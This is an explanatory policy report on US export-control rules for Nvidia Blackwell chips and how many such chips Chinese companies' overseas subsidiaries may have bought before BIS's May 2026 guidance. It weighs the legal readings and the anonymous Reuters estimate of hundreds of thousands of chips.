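# How many Nvidia Blackwell chips did Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy before the May 2026 US guidance?

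## What are Blackwell chips, and how do Chinese companies get to use them abroad?

Blackwell is the generation of AI chips that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has sold since late 2024. The United States bars their sale to China. But many Chinese companies own subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and for a little over a year it was unclear whether those subsidiaries could buy Blackwell chips without a US licence. The uncertainty began on 13 May 2025, when the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days. On 31 May 2026, the department issued guidance that Chinese-owned buyers abroad need a licence and had needed one all along. How many chips the subsidiaries bought between those dates is still unknown.

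No official count has come to light, and the only known estimate comes from an unnamed source. *US govt plugs gap in advanced chip exports to Chinese entities* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story by the Indian news agency ANI, reports that a person with deep knowledge of the supply chain told Reuters the number could be hundreds of thousands of chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on X that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", but this was his inference and he gave no number. Nvidia denies that its partners ever acted on the alleged gap.

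The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls and issues export licences, which permit sellers to send controlled products to foreign buyers. On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the headquarters test, under which a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another listed country, wherever the buyer is located.

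### The chip and the rack

A Blackwell chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, the chip has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, called dies, joined by a link fast enough that they work as one GPU.

Because each Blackwell chip contains two dies, counts can differ by a factor of two depending on which is being counted. In late 2025 Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The research group Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, so the number of whole chips was three million. A supply-chain source who speaks of "hundreds of thousands of chips" presumably means whole chips, but if the source means dies, the number of chips is half as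 large.

The first version to sell in volume was the B200. The B300, or Blackwell Ultra, followed in mid-2025 with more memory. Most buyers get them inside larger systems, the GB200 and GB300, which pair two Blackwell chips with one of Nvidia's Grace processors, an ordinary CPU. These systems usually come as an NVL72 rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet that, by Nvidia's specification, connects 72 Blackwell chips and 36 Grace processors so that they act as a single huge GPU. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes and its power draw as 120 kilowatts. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 Blackwell chips would fill about 1,390 racks weighing nearly 1,900 tonnes. Buying and running that much equipment generates invoices, customs entries and electricity bills, even if nobody publishes them.

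The US has at times let Nvidia sell weaker chips in China, including the H20 and the H200, which belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under US export limits and sold it in China from February 2024 until April 2025, when the US began to require a licence for it. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but its fast memory makes it good at inference, which means running a finished model. The US lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

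The H200, the best of the Hopper chips, has no such handicap. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) rated it almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow its export, but little seems to have followed at first. By May 2026, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not yet formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Blackwell chips were not approved for export at any point in this period. The administration had turned down even the B30A, a rumoured Blackwell variant for the Chinese market.

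### A common unit for different chips

Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. These operations are arithmetic on short, rough numbers, which AI models tolerate well. By this measure, a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, a rate ChinaTalk also uses, citing Epoch AI, so 100,000 B200s equal about 250,000 H100s.

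ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which have the combined computing power of about 224,000 H100s, or about 90,000 B200s. If the anonymous estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries acquired more computing power in a year than all those H20s provided.

The H100-equivalent is based on specifications on paper and leaves out memory and software, which is why the H20 scores so badly despite being arguably better than the H100 at inference. Estimates of smuggled and rented computing power often use H100-equivalents, while the Reuters figure is a number of chips, so comparing the two without converting gives an error of a factor of 2.5.

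### From Nvidia to the user

A B200 chip passes through several companies before it reaches Malaysia. Nvidia designs it, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and Nvidia then usually sells it to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which builds chips into working machines. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to the server maker, so its accounts may show a sale to that company even though someone else ends up with the chip. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Owners* that this limits its own estimates.

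The server maker sells the finished rack to an intermediary, often a "neocloud", a young company that rents out AI chips. The neocloud installs the rack in a data centre, for example in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Another firm may own the building and supply the floor space, electricity and cooling. A customer then logs in, possibly from another country, and uses the chips.

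In March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a plan for ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to use Blackwell servers in Malaysia. The server maker Aivres would supply 500 NVL72 racks to Aolani Cloud, which would own and run them there for ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

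In that plan, one company both owns and operates the hardware. But outside investors sometimes own AI hardware through a company set up for the purpose and have a cloud firm run it. The seller, owner, operator and user are then four different companies. This is a large part of why the number of chips bought by subsidiaries is so hard to establish. Counting those purchases requires knowing who owns the racks, which depends on private contracts. Shipping records list a seller and a recipient, and a visit to the data centre shows who runs it, but neither establishes ownership.

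### Three routes, and how to tell them apart

Press reports often fail to distinguish between three ways a Chinese company can use Blackwell chips, each of which has its own test. Suppose Lanting, a fictional software firm in Hangzhou, wholly owns a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur called Lanting Malaysia.

In a subsidiary purchase, a Chinese-owned company outside China buys the chips and owns them. Lanting Malaysia orders ten NVL72 racks from a server maker, pays for them and installs them in a hall it leases in Johor. The group now owns 720 Blackwell chips, even though it doesn't own the building, and none of the chips has entered China.

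In a rental, a non-Chinese company owns chips outside China, and the Chinese company uses them over a network. Here a Singaporean cloud firm buys the ten racks, and Lanting's engineers log in from Hangzhou and pay by the month. TechSpot, summarising the *Financial Times*, describes Alibaba and ByteDance working this way in Singapore and Malaysia, under long leases that leave legal control of the hardware with the operator. US rules generally permitted this during the non-enforcement period. BIS tightened them in November 2026 by announcing a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, aimed at remote access, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

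Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries can rent chips as well as buy them. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance's Singapore unit, Spring, had access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. Spring rented those chips from Nscale, a British cloud company, so they don't count as subsidiary purchases.

A chip is smuggled if it physically enters China without a licence. The Singaporean firm tells the server maker that the racks are for Johor, then has them repacked and flown to Shanghai, where Lanting takes delivery. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese filings in which a GB300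 NVL72 rack serves as security for a Shanghai loan, while the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says that racks went to Malaysia under licence. Both accounts could be true, since a rack shipped legally to Malaysia could later be moved to China.

Chips bought by an overseas subsidiary can also be smuggled into China later. If Lanting Malaysia buys ten racks in June and secretly sends them to Shanghai in August, adding separate estimates of subsidiary purchases and smuggling could count the same 720 chips twice.

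### Why Southeast Asia

The most obvious reason Chinese companies use chips abroad is that they cannot get enough at home. The US bars Blackwell sales to China, and when Washington offered the H200, the Chinese authorities asked the big technology firms to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. Domestic chips are also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies, concludes that shortages of computing power were holding the industry back.

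Chinese companies also have customers outside China. ByteDance wanted the Malaysian racks for research abroad and to meet growing global demand for its AI, according to Reuters' summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report. Alibaba's cloud division has operated in Kuala Lumpur since 2017 and opened its sixth Malaysian data centre in November 2026. The sixth centre should not be counted as evidence of Nvidia purchases, because the headline of ServerNews' Russian report on the opening, *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии и сделала ставку на импортозамещение* (2026), refers to Alibaba's bet on replacing foreign AI chips.

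Large deployments also need land and power, and Johor and its neighbours have been adding capacity on the scale required. The 500 racks of the ByteDance plan would draw 60 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, and 100,000 Blackwell chips in such racks would draw about 167. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported that Aolani had about 80 megawatts committed in Malaysia for 2026 and had signed letters of intent for another 500, with operations due to begin in the second half of 2027. Some of the landlords are familiar to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs sites in Singapore, Johor, Batam in Indonesia and Greater Bangkok, began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, which still owns a quarter of it. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) points out that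 a delivery to Singapore or Malaysia does not look like a shipment to China, which would appeal to a buyer with something to hide.

Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from training AI models on chips abroad. Parts of the training of Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models ran on overseas clusters, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised by TechSpot. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals so far. The reporting is plausible, however, because the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and the training data has to be sent only once. The data can even be carried by hand. Asia Times describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there to process it.

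## Was it legal for overseas subsidiaries to buy them?

Renting chips abroad was generally legal, but officials and lawyers disagree about whether Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could buy them without a licence. BIS says sellers needed a licence throughout. Some Trump administration officials and export-control lawyers think sellers didn't need one for about a year. The regulations support BIS's position, because the licence requirement was never removed from them. But in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing that requirement, and it made no exception for Chinese subsidiaries.

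### How the requirement moved

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added the headquarters test to § 744.23(a)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. The test took effect on 17 November 2023.

At the time, most US controls on advanced chips depended on the destination. From 2023, sellers needed a licence to ship these chips to any of 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, whoever the customer was, according to Hawkins's Bloomberg article *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. Malaysia and Singapore were not on that list. However, the headquarters test covered companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China), and their subsidiaries. Without this test, a Chinese company could have bought chips in Johor, Malaysia, that it could not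 buy in Shanghai.

A seller broke the original clause only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Companies also wondered from the start whether a firm could have more than one ultimate parent under the clause, which would matter for a joint venture with a Chinese partner, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*. BIS did not answer that question in 2026 either.

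In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, replaced this arrangement for the most powerful chips. BIS moved them from § 744.23(a)(3) to a new worldwide license requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). That requirement covered a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia too, so these chips no longer needed a separate clause about headquarters.

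Baker McKenzie describes the result as a pure destination control, meaning that the need for a licence now depended on where the chips went, not on who owned the buyer. The new provision was also stricter because, as Hogan Lovells points out, it imposes strict liability. A seller would be in violation even if its customer had lied about having a Chinese parent.

This move caused the whole dispute. When the headquarters test was separate, in § 744.23, BIS could have kept it while dropping everything the AI Diffusion Rule added. In § 742.6, the test became part of a general requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters had to work out for themselves whether the headquarters test still applied.

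Only the stronger chips had moved out of § 744.23. US rules sort advanced chips into an ".a" group, which includes Blackwell, and a weaker ".b" group, which stayed in that section and remained subject to the headquarters test. Read literally, the regulations after May 2025 required a licence to sell a weaker chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to sell the same subsidiary a Blackwell. Hogan Lovells lists this among the possibilities that exporters had to consider. It is hard to believe that anyone at BIS intended this result, which supports the agency's account of its purpose but gives less support to its account of what it had told exporters.

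### The announcement of May 2025

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS criticised the rule for burdening American companies and downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status. It promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. The press release did not mention the headquarters test or explain which controls exporters should follow in the meantime.

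Alongside the press release, BIS issued warnings, including one for foreign companies that train AI models for parties headquartered in Country Group D:5, which includes China. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS might add such a company to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no export rule. This warning concerned how the chips were used and contained no advice for exporters on selling to Chinese subsidiaries.

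The formal rescission took a year and a half. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Hawkins reports that the administration twice drafted rules that would have made the dispute obsolete. BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Throughout the non-enforcement period, the rule remained in the federal code, but enforcement officials had instructions to ignore it.

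### Two readings of the same rules

Suppose a server maker sold ten Blackwell racks without a licence in September 2025 to Lanting Malaysia, a fictional subsidiary of a Hangzhou software firm.

BIS's view is that the server maker broke the law by not applying for a licence under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). According to its May 2026 guidance, sales to Chinese-owned companies in any country began to require a licence in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another section as part of a larger scheme. BIS then declined to enforce the new parts of the scheme, but this policy did not cover the licence requirement because it was older than the scheme.

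According to Hawkins's sources, some Trump officials and export-control practitioners privately told colleagues that the licence requirement was not in effect until BIS issued its guidance on 31 May 2026. The argument for this view rests on the history of the rules. After January 2025, § 744.23 no longer covered Blackwell chips, and the only provision that required a licence for Lanting Malaysia's racks came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule, but it did not restore the old clause in § 744.23.

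The wording of the 2025 announcement supports the second reading. In its 2026 guidance, BIS says it had declined to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". But Kessler's instruction, as BIS published it, covered the whole AI Diffusion Rule. The closest support for BIS's account is a few lines earlier in the press release, where BIS objects to "new requirements" that would have stifled innovation. A lawyer could argue from that phrase that the instruction covered only the new requirements, but few exporters would have read it that way unprompted.

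However, if the announcement had suspended the whole AI Diffusion Rule, as the second reading holds, server makers could have shipped Blackwell racks straight to China, because the rule was, as Hawkins notes, the only broad restriction on AI chip exports still on the books. Nobody seems to have believed that they could. People in the trade widely understood that BIS would keep enforcing its controls on the 45 countries, although the press release did not mention those either. Exporters who inferred this could also have inferred that the older control on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries was still in force. The inference was easier for China itself, since keeping Blackwell chips out of the country was declared policy.

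*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS published on 15 January, in the middle of the non-enforcement period, also supports BIS's position. The rule opened the way for H200 sales to China by moving licence applications for such chips from a presumption of denial, under which BIS normally refuses, to case-by-case review. It expressly kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a company such as Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s in China than through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

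BIS would have had little reason to write this review policy into § 742.6 if it thought the disputed licence requirement for the same items had lapsed, although a review policy does not itself oblige anyone to apply. The rule appeared four months before the dispute became public, so BIS did not adopt its position in May 2026 to escape embarrassment. Some exporters had also acted on the understanding that the requirement still applied. Hawkins reports that firms applied for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, but does not say whether BIS granted any.

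### What Congress's auditor found

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided a closely related question. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked it whether the 2025 press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Commerce replied that the press release only announced the start of a process and described how the department would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected this argument. It found that the planned rescission was unfinished, but that the instruction not to enforce was final, applied to every exporter and changed what they had to do, so Commerce should have submitted it.

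Both sides of the subsidiary dispute can cite GAO's decision. GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and Commerce had confirmed that the rule was still in the federal code. If so, a seller without a licence was breaking the written law, whoever the buyer was. But GAO also found that the announcement had in practice suspended the rule's licensing requirements. The provisions GAO cited include § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which BIS now relies on. The decision does not discuss the headquarters test.

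GAO wrote that non-enforcement "effectively sets aside the AI Diffusion Rule's revisions to EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Baker McKenzie takes this to mean that the unrevised text returned, including the 2023 clause, so that from May 2025 exporters were in effect again subject to the old test of who the buyer was. It calls this a snapback. BIS reaches the same practical result, but its guidance places the current requirement in § 742.6. The difference could matter in a prosecution. A server maker that did not know that Lanting Malaysia had a Chinese parent would have a defence under the old clause, but Hogan Lovells warns that it would have none under § 742.6.

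The unlicensed sale to Lanting Malaysia was probably a violation, although BIS's position is awkward because it relies on the text of a rule that it had publicly said it would not enforce. Non-enforcement does not repeal a requirement, and no document published before the guidance explicitly exempted Chinese subsidiaries. The server maker had a reasonable excuse, because the government had announced that it would not enforce the rule and had not said that part of it still applied. That excuse is weaker for sales after 15 January 2026, when BIS published its policy of denying licences to such buyers.

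### Why the doubt concerned server makers

An Nvidia official told the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin that the May 2026 guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had clearly imposed a licence requirement on it in a letter. A requirement addressed to Nvidia by name does not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, so a failure to enforce the rule would not have affected it.

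Little is public about this letter. Reuters gave neither its date nor its wording. It may date from April 2025, when the US began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions new restrictions on "certain companies' AI chips" that month. Even less is public about AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. Hawkins reports that AMD, like Nvidia, faces its own controls on sales of AI chips to Chinese customers anywhere, but does not say whether they take the form of a letter. AMD did not respond to either news organisation's request for comment.

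The letter matters less than it first appears, because Nvidia seldom sells to the final buyer. If a server maker in Taiwan delivers ten racks to Chinese-owned Lanting Malaysia, the seller is the server maker, but the letter went to Nvidia. An Nvidia official acknowledged this distinction to Hawkins, saying that the argument that no licence was necessary applied to the companies that assemble the chips into servers but not to Nvidia's direct shipments.

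Nvidia offers only an assurance about these companies. Its spokesperson called the loophole a "social media story" and said that its partners had consistently operated as though the loophole did not exist. That may be true, and a server maker that depends on Nvidia for supply has good reason not to embarrass it. But Nvidia was describing the conduct of many independent firms, and the letter is not evidence of how they behaved.

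Server makers seem to have remained unsure of the rules even after the guidance. BIS controls bare chips and computers containing them under different codes, and companies asked whether the guidance covered both. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed on 17 June that it did. A Blackwell chip needs a licence for a Chinese-owned buyer whether it is sold alone or inside a server.

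### The memo

The dispute might have stayed among specialists without "The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated Friday, 29 May 2026. People outside the administration wrote it, according to Hawkins's sources, and it spread quickly through the government. The paper described how the May 2025 decisions had opened two gaps in the controls, one for chips that Chinese subsidiaries buy from server makers and one for chips that Chinese companies have made to order. It concluded that the United States now effectively had no restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday.

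The memo overstated its case, because even if both gaps were real, direct shipments to China and the other listed countries still needed a licence, as did Nvidia's own sales to Chinese companies anywhere. To use the first gap, a Chinese company would have had to buy the racks from a willing server maker and keep them abroad.

The memo's most damaging allegation was that BIS had issued a "written advisory opinion" to a company in spring 2026, confirming that exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries needed no licence. The memo gave no evidence, and a BIS official told Hawkins that the allegation was false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said that the agency was reviewing its records. A less formal confirmation, such as an email from a BIS employee to an exporter, therefore remains possible.

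A company holding such a document would have had a far better excuse than one that had only read the press release, and far less reason to hesitate over a large order. But the claim is unsupported, the paper making it is unsigned, and the agency denies it, so it should have almost no effect on an estimate of how many chips the subsidiaries bought.

### What the guidance changed

The guidance stated how BIS read existing regulations and did not amend them. A spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin that it clarified requirements "in place since 2023", and most trade lawyers who commented publicly read it the same way. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls, but the lawyers and industry insiders Liu (2026) interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* thought the effects could be limited, since the guidance clarified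 old law more than it created a new curb. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, advised exporters not to treat non-enforcement as a "blanket safe harbor".

The law firms acknowledge that the legal position had been unclear. Crowell & Moring says the 2025 announcement created uncertainty about whether BIS had suspended the older control too. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* says the announcement changed no requirement from before 2025, but that "inadvertent violations due to industry-wide confusion" are possible. Both firms wrote after BIS had stated its position, for clients who need to stay on good terms with the agency, so their notes are better evidence of what a prudent exporter should do now than of what lawyers were telling server makers in the autumn of 2025. The practitioners who took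 the opposite view spoke only in private.

Some critics of the administration have read more into the guidance than it contains. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, infers that American firms had sold chips to Chinese ones, partly because BIS allowed data centres to keep using chips they already had. BIS may only have been allowing for the possibility of such sales. FDD also argues that Commerce's silence produced a loophole, but it calls for action against "unlawfully procured" chips. If the silence had suspended the requirement, the purchases would have been lawful.

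The guidance increased the legal risk for companies that had already sold to Chinese subsidiaries. In it, BIS refers exporters to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing their own violations, and Greenberg Traurig suspects this signals closer attention to past sales. The government has five years to act, according to the law firm Pillsbury's comment on the GAO decision, so a sale made in September 2025 could lead to enforcement action until September 2030.

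Companies can be penalized for export violations even when they misunderstood the law. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows. Miller & Chevalier report that the company's compliance staff had applied a legal test that does not appear in the export regulations. The case involved more than a legal mistake, since the company had shifted the work to South Korea to avoid losing a customer's business. Even so, it suggests that a server maker that relied on its own reading of a press release might also be penalized.

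Because of its presumption of denial, BIS probably licensed few, if any, sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese subsidiaries, so a large total would consist mainly of unlicensed sales. A company that made unlicensed sales can now report them to BIS in confidence or stay silent, but it is unlikely to publish a figure either way. The absence of public admissions is therefore weak evidence that the sales did not happen.

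### The separate dispute over TSMC

The second gap alleged in the memo concerns chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made by a foundry such as TSMC. Press reports on the loophole often mention both gaps, but these chips are not Nvidia products, so they don't count as Blackwell purchases.

In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made millions of processors for a customer that passed them on to Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that Chinese firms had used shell companies and intermediary designers to get round the controls. BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, a day after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip of the ".a" group unless there are specific grounds to conclude otherwise. The rule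 also introduced reporting duties and a form for vetting customers.

BIS never announced that it would stop enforcing this second rule, and Miller & Chevalier confirm that it remained in effect. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, argues that it had nevertheless stopped working. He told Hawkins that the AI Diffusion Rule provided a crucial legal basis for the due diligence rule. The presumption puts a suspicious chip into the controlled group, but § 742.6 creates the duty to get a licence for it. If BIS does not enforce § 742.6, TSMC can classify the chip correctly and still deliver it to a customer in most countries without a licence.

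BIS also denied that this gap existed, and an official said the agency was considering further guidance. The May 2026 guidance appears to close part of it, since a licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies in any country should cover chips from TSMC as well as servers from Taiwan. McGuire, the former State Department official, objected that the guidance did not settle whether BIS was enforcing the foundry's duty to investigate its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. That duty matters most when the customer is a front company hiding its Chinese owner. A Chinese company using this route would also have needed production capacity at TSMC, which had reportedly sold out its most advanced production through 2028.

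## Where does the figure of hundreds of thousands come from?

The figure comes from one unnamed person, whose estimate Reuters reported in a single sentence on 31 May 2026. Two former US officials have also said that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries got large numbers of chips, but neither is known to have given a number.

### The Reuters sentence

Freifeld and Potkin attributed the figure to one chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge", who put the number of chips exported in the year since the Trump administration opened the gap "in the hundreds of thousands". They reported nothing else about the estimate and wrote that it was "unclear how many of the chips have been exported" in that time.

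"Hundreds of thousands" literally means anything from 200,000 to just under a million, but the source may have had a narrower range in mind or only meant "a great many". Reuters did not explain how the source arrived at the number. It could be a total from delivery schedules or, less reliably, something the source heard from colleagues. The period is also unclear, because "the year" is the reporters' wording, and the source may have meant calendar 2025 or included undelivered orders.

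The most serious omission is who owns the chips. Reuters wrote about chips that companies had "exported", not chips that subsidiaries had bought. For example, under the plan for 500 racks in Malaysia, Aolani Cloud would own the racks and run them for ByteDance. Someone in the supply chain could know how many racks were going to Johor and which Chinese company would use them without having seen the contract that settles who owns them. If that person counted the racks as ByteDance's, the total would include 36,000 chips that no Chinese subsidiary bought.

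Reuters presumably knows who the source is and thought the person credible. Someone with supply-chain knowledge is also likely to know more about these sales than a former official. But the description could fit an analyst or a manager at a server maker, parts supplier or distributor, and their motives would differ. For example, a server maker that had turned away Chinese-owned buyers would want the gap closed and might exaggerate its rivals' sales.

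### Which chips the source was counting

Reuters published at least two versions of the story that day. The first, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (Freifeld, 2026), named three products that might have gone through the gap: Nvidia's Blackwell, its successor Rubin, and AMD's competing MI350x. The revised version names only Blackwell and doesn't explain the change. The sentence with the estimate is the same in both, but "the chips" in it originally included AMD's. A reader of the revised story would naturally take it as an estimate of Blackwell chips only.

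Rubin cannot account for much of the total, since it was still described as "forthcoming" in mid-June 2026. AMD's chips could account for some of it, as could Nvidia's older H200s, which neither version mentions but which fell under the same disputed licence requirement. Even if the total includes these chips, most of it is probably Blackwell, because Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD and Blackwell was its main product by then. It would still be safer to treat the estimate as an upper limit on how many Blackwell chips this source believed were involved.

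The revised version also added the anonymous memo, a comment from BIS and Nvidia's reply. The estimate was already in the first version, so the reporters may have obtained it independently of the memo, but the source could have read the memo, which was dated two days earlier. The first version credits Potkin with additional reporting from Singapore, a good place to find someone who knows about deliveries to the region. Reuters did not say which reporter spoke to the source.

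### What McGuire and Khan knew

Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, went further than Reuters. He posted that Chinese companies "have been buying these chips, very likely at scale", which states the buying as a fact and only the scale as very likely.

McGuire was more careful two weeks later, when Schneider (2026) interviewed him for the ChinaTalk podcast in *Emergency Pod*. He said he did not know who had used the gap "or in what magnitude". He did know that companies were telling people the route was legal, and he had heard "a lot of rumors" that "some things were shipped". His evidence for deliveries was therefore rumour, and "some things" is a much weaker claim than "at scale". Elsewhere in the interview he spoke of "completely open-spigot sales" to Chinese companies, but his cautious statements deserve more weight because he made them when describing what he knew.

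He told Schneider that companies "eventually" began to take the regulations literally, which suggests that they started after May 2025. If so, the subsidiaries had less than a year to buy the chips, and a total in the hundreds of thousands would have required faster deliveries than if they had started that May.

McGuire knows the rules well. His testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), describes his work on export controls at the White House and the State Department. When he testified, he was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which gave him contacts in the industry but no obvious access to delivery records. He calls himself a big critic of selling AI chips to China, and large purchases through an accidental gap would strengthen his case. His admission that he did not know how large they were is more believable because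 it did not help that case.

Saif Khan, the former Biden administration official, has called large shipments an "open secret". The phrase implies that many people in the industry knew about them, but it includes no number, buyer or delivery to check. Khan's work on the AI Diffusion Rule ended before the non-enforcement period began, so he must have learned anything he knows about the shipments outside that job. Like McGuire, he thinks the administration's handling of the rule undermined the controls.

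McGuire's and Khan's statements make it more likely that some purchases took place, but they give much less support to the figure of hundreds of thousands. They and the Reuters source may have been hearing the same talk within a small industry. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be.

### Did BIS admit that sales took place?

McGuire also argued that BIS had in effect admitted the sales, because its guidance let data centres keep their chips. FDD drew the same conclusion. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since BIS would have had little reason to allow this if no data centres had the chips.

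The guidance's wording supports a weaker claim. BIS wrote that "bona fide operators of data centers" do not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips "because of this guidance". It did not mention any sale, buyer or chip model. The permission applies to data center operators, who may not be Chinese and may not own the chips. For example, a Malaysian firm that runs a data center housing other companies' servers would qualify.

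BIS had a legal reason to include such a sentence even if it knew of no sales. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, store or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. Once BIS announced that sales to Chinese subsidiaries had needed a licence all along, a cautious operator with a Chinese-owned customer might have concluded that it had to switch the machines off that day. Baker McKenzie reads the sentence as relief from this prohibition for operators that "may have obtained" chips contrary to the guidance.

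According to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Under Secretary Kessler in July why Chinese companies could keep any Blackwell chips they "may have gotten" through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence for their chips should disclose the violation themselves, which Huizenga called talking in circles. Neither the question nor the answer confirmed that any company had such chips.

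The guidance therefore shows that BIS thought sales were possible, and perhaps likely enough to plan for. It doesn't indicate how many chips were sold, because BIS would have needed the same sentence whether the sales came to ten racks or ten thousand.

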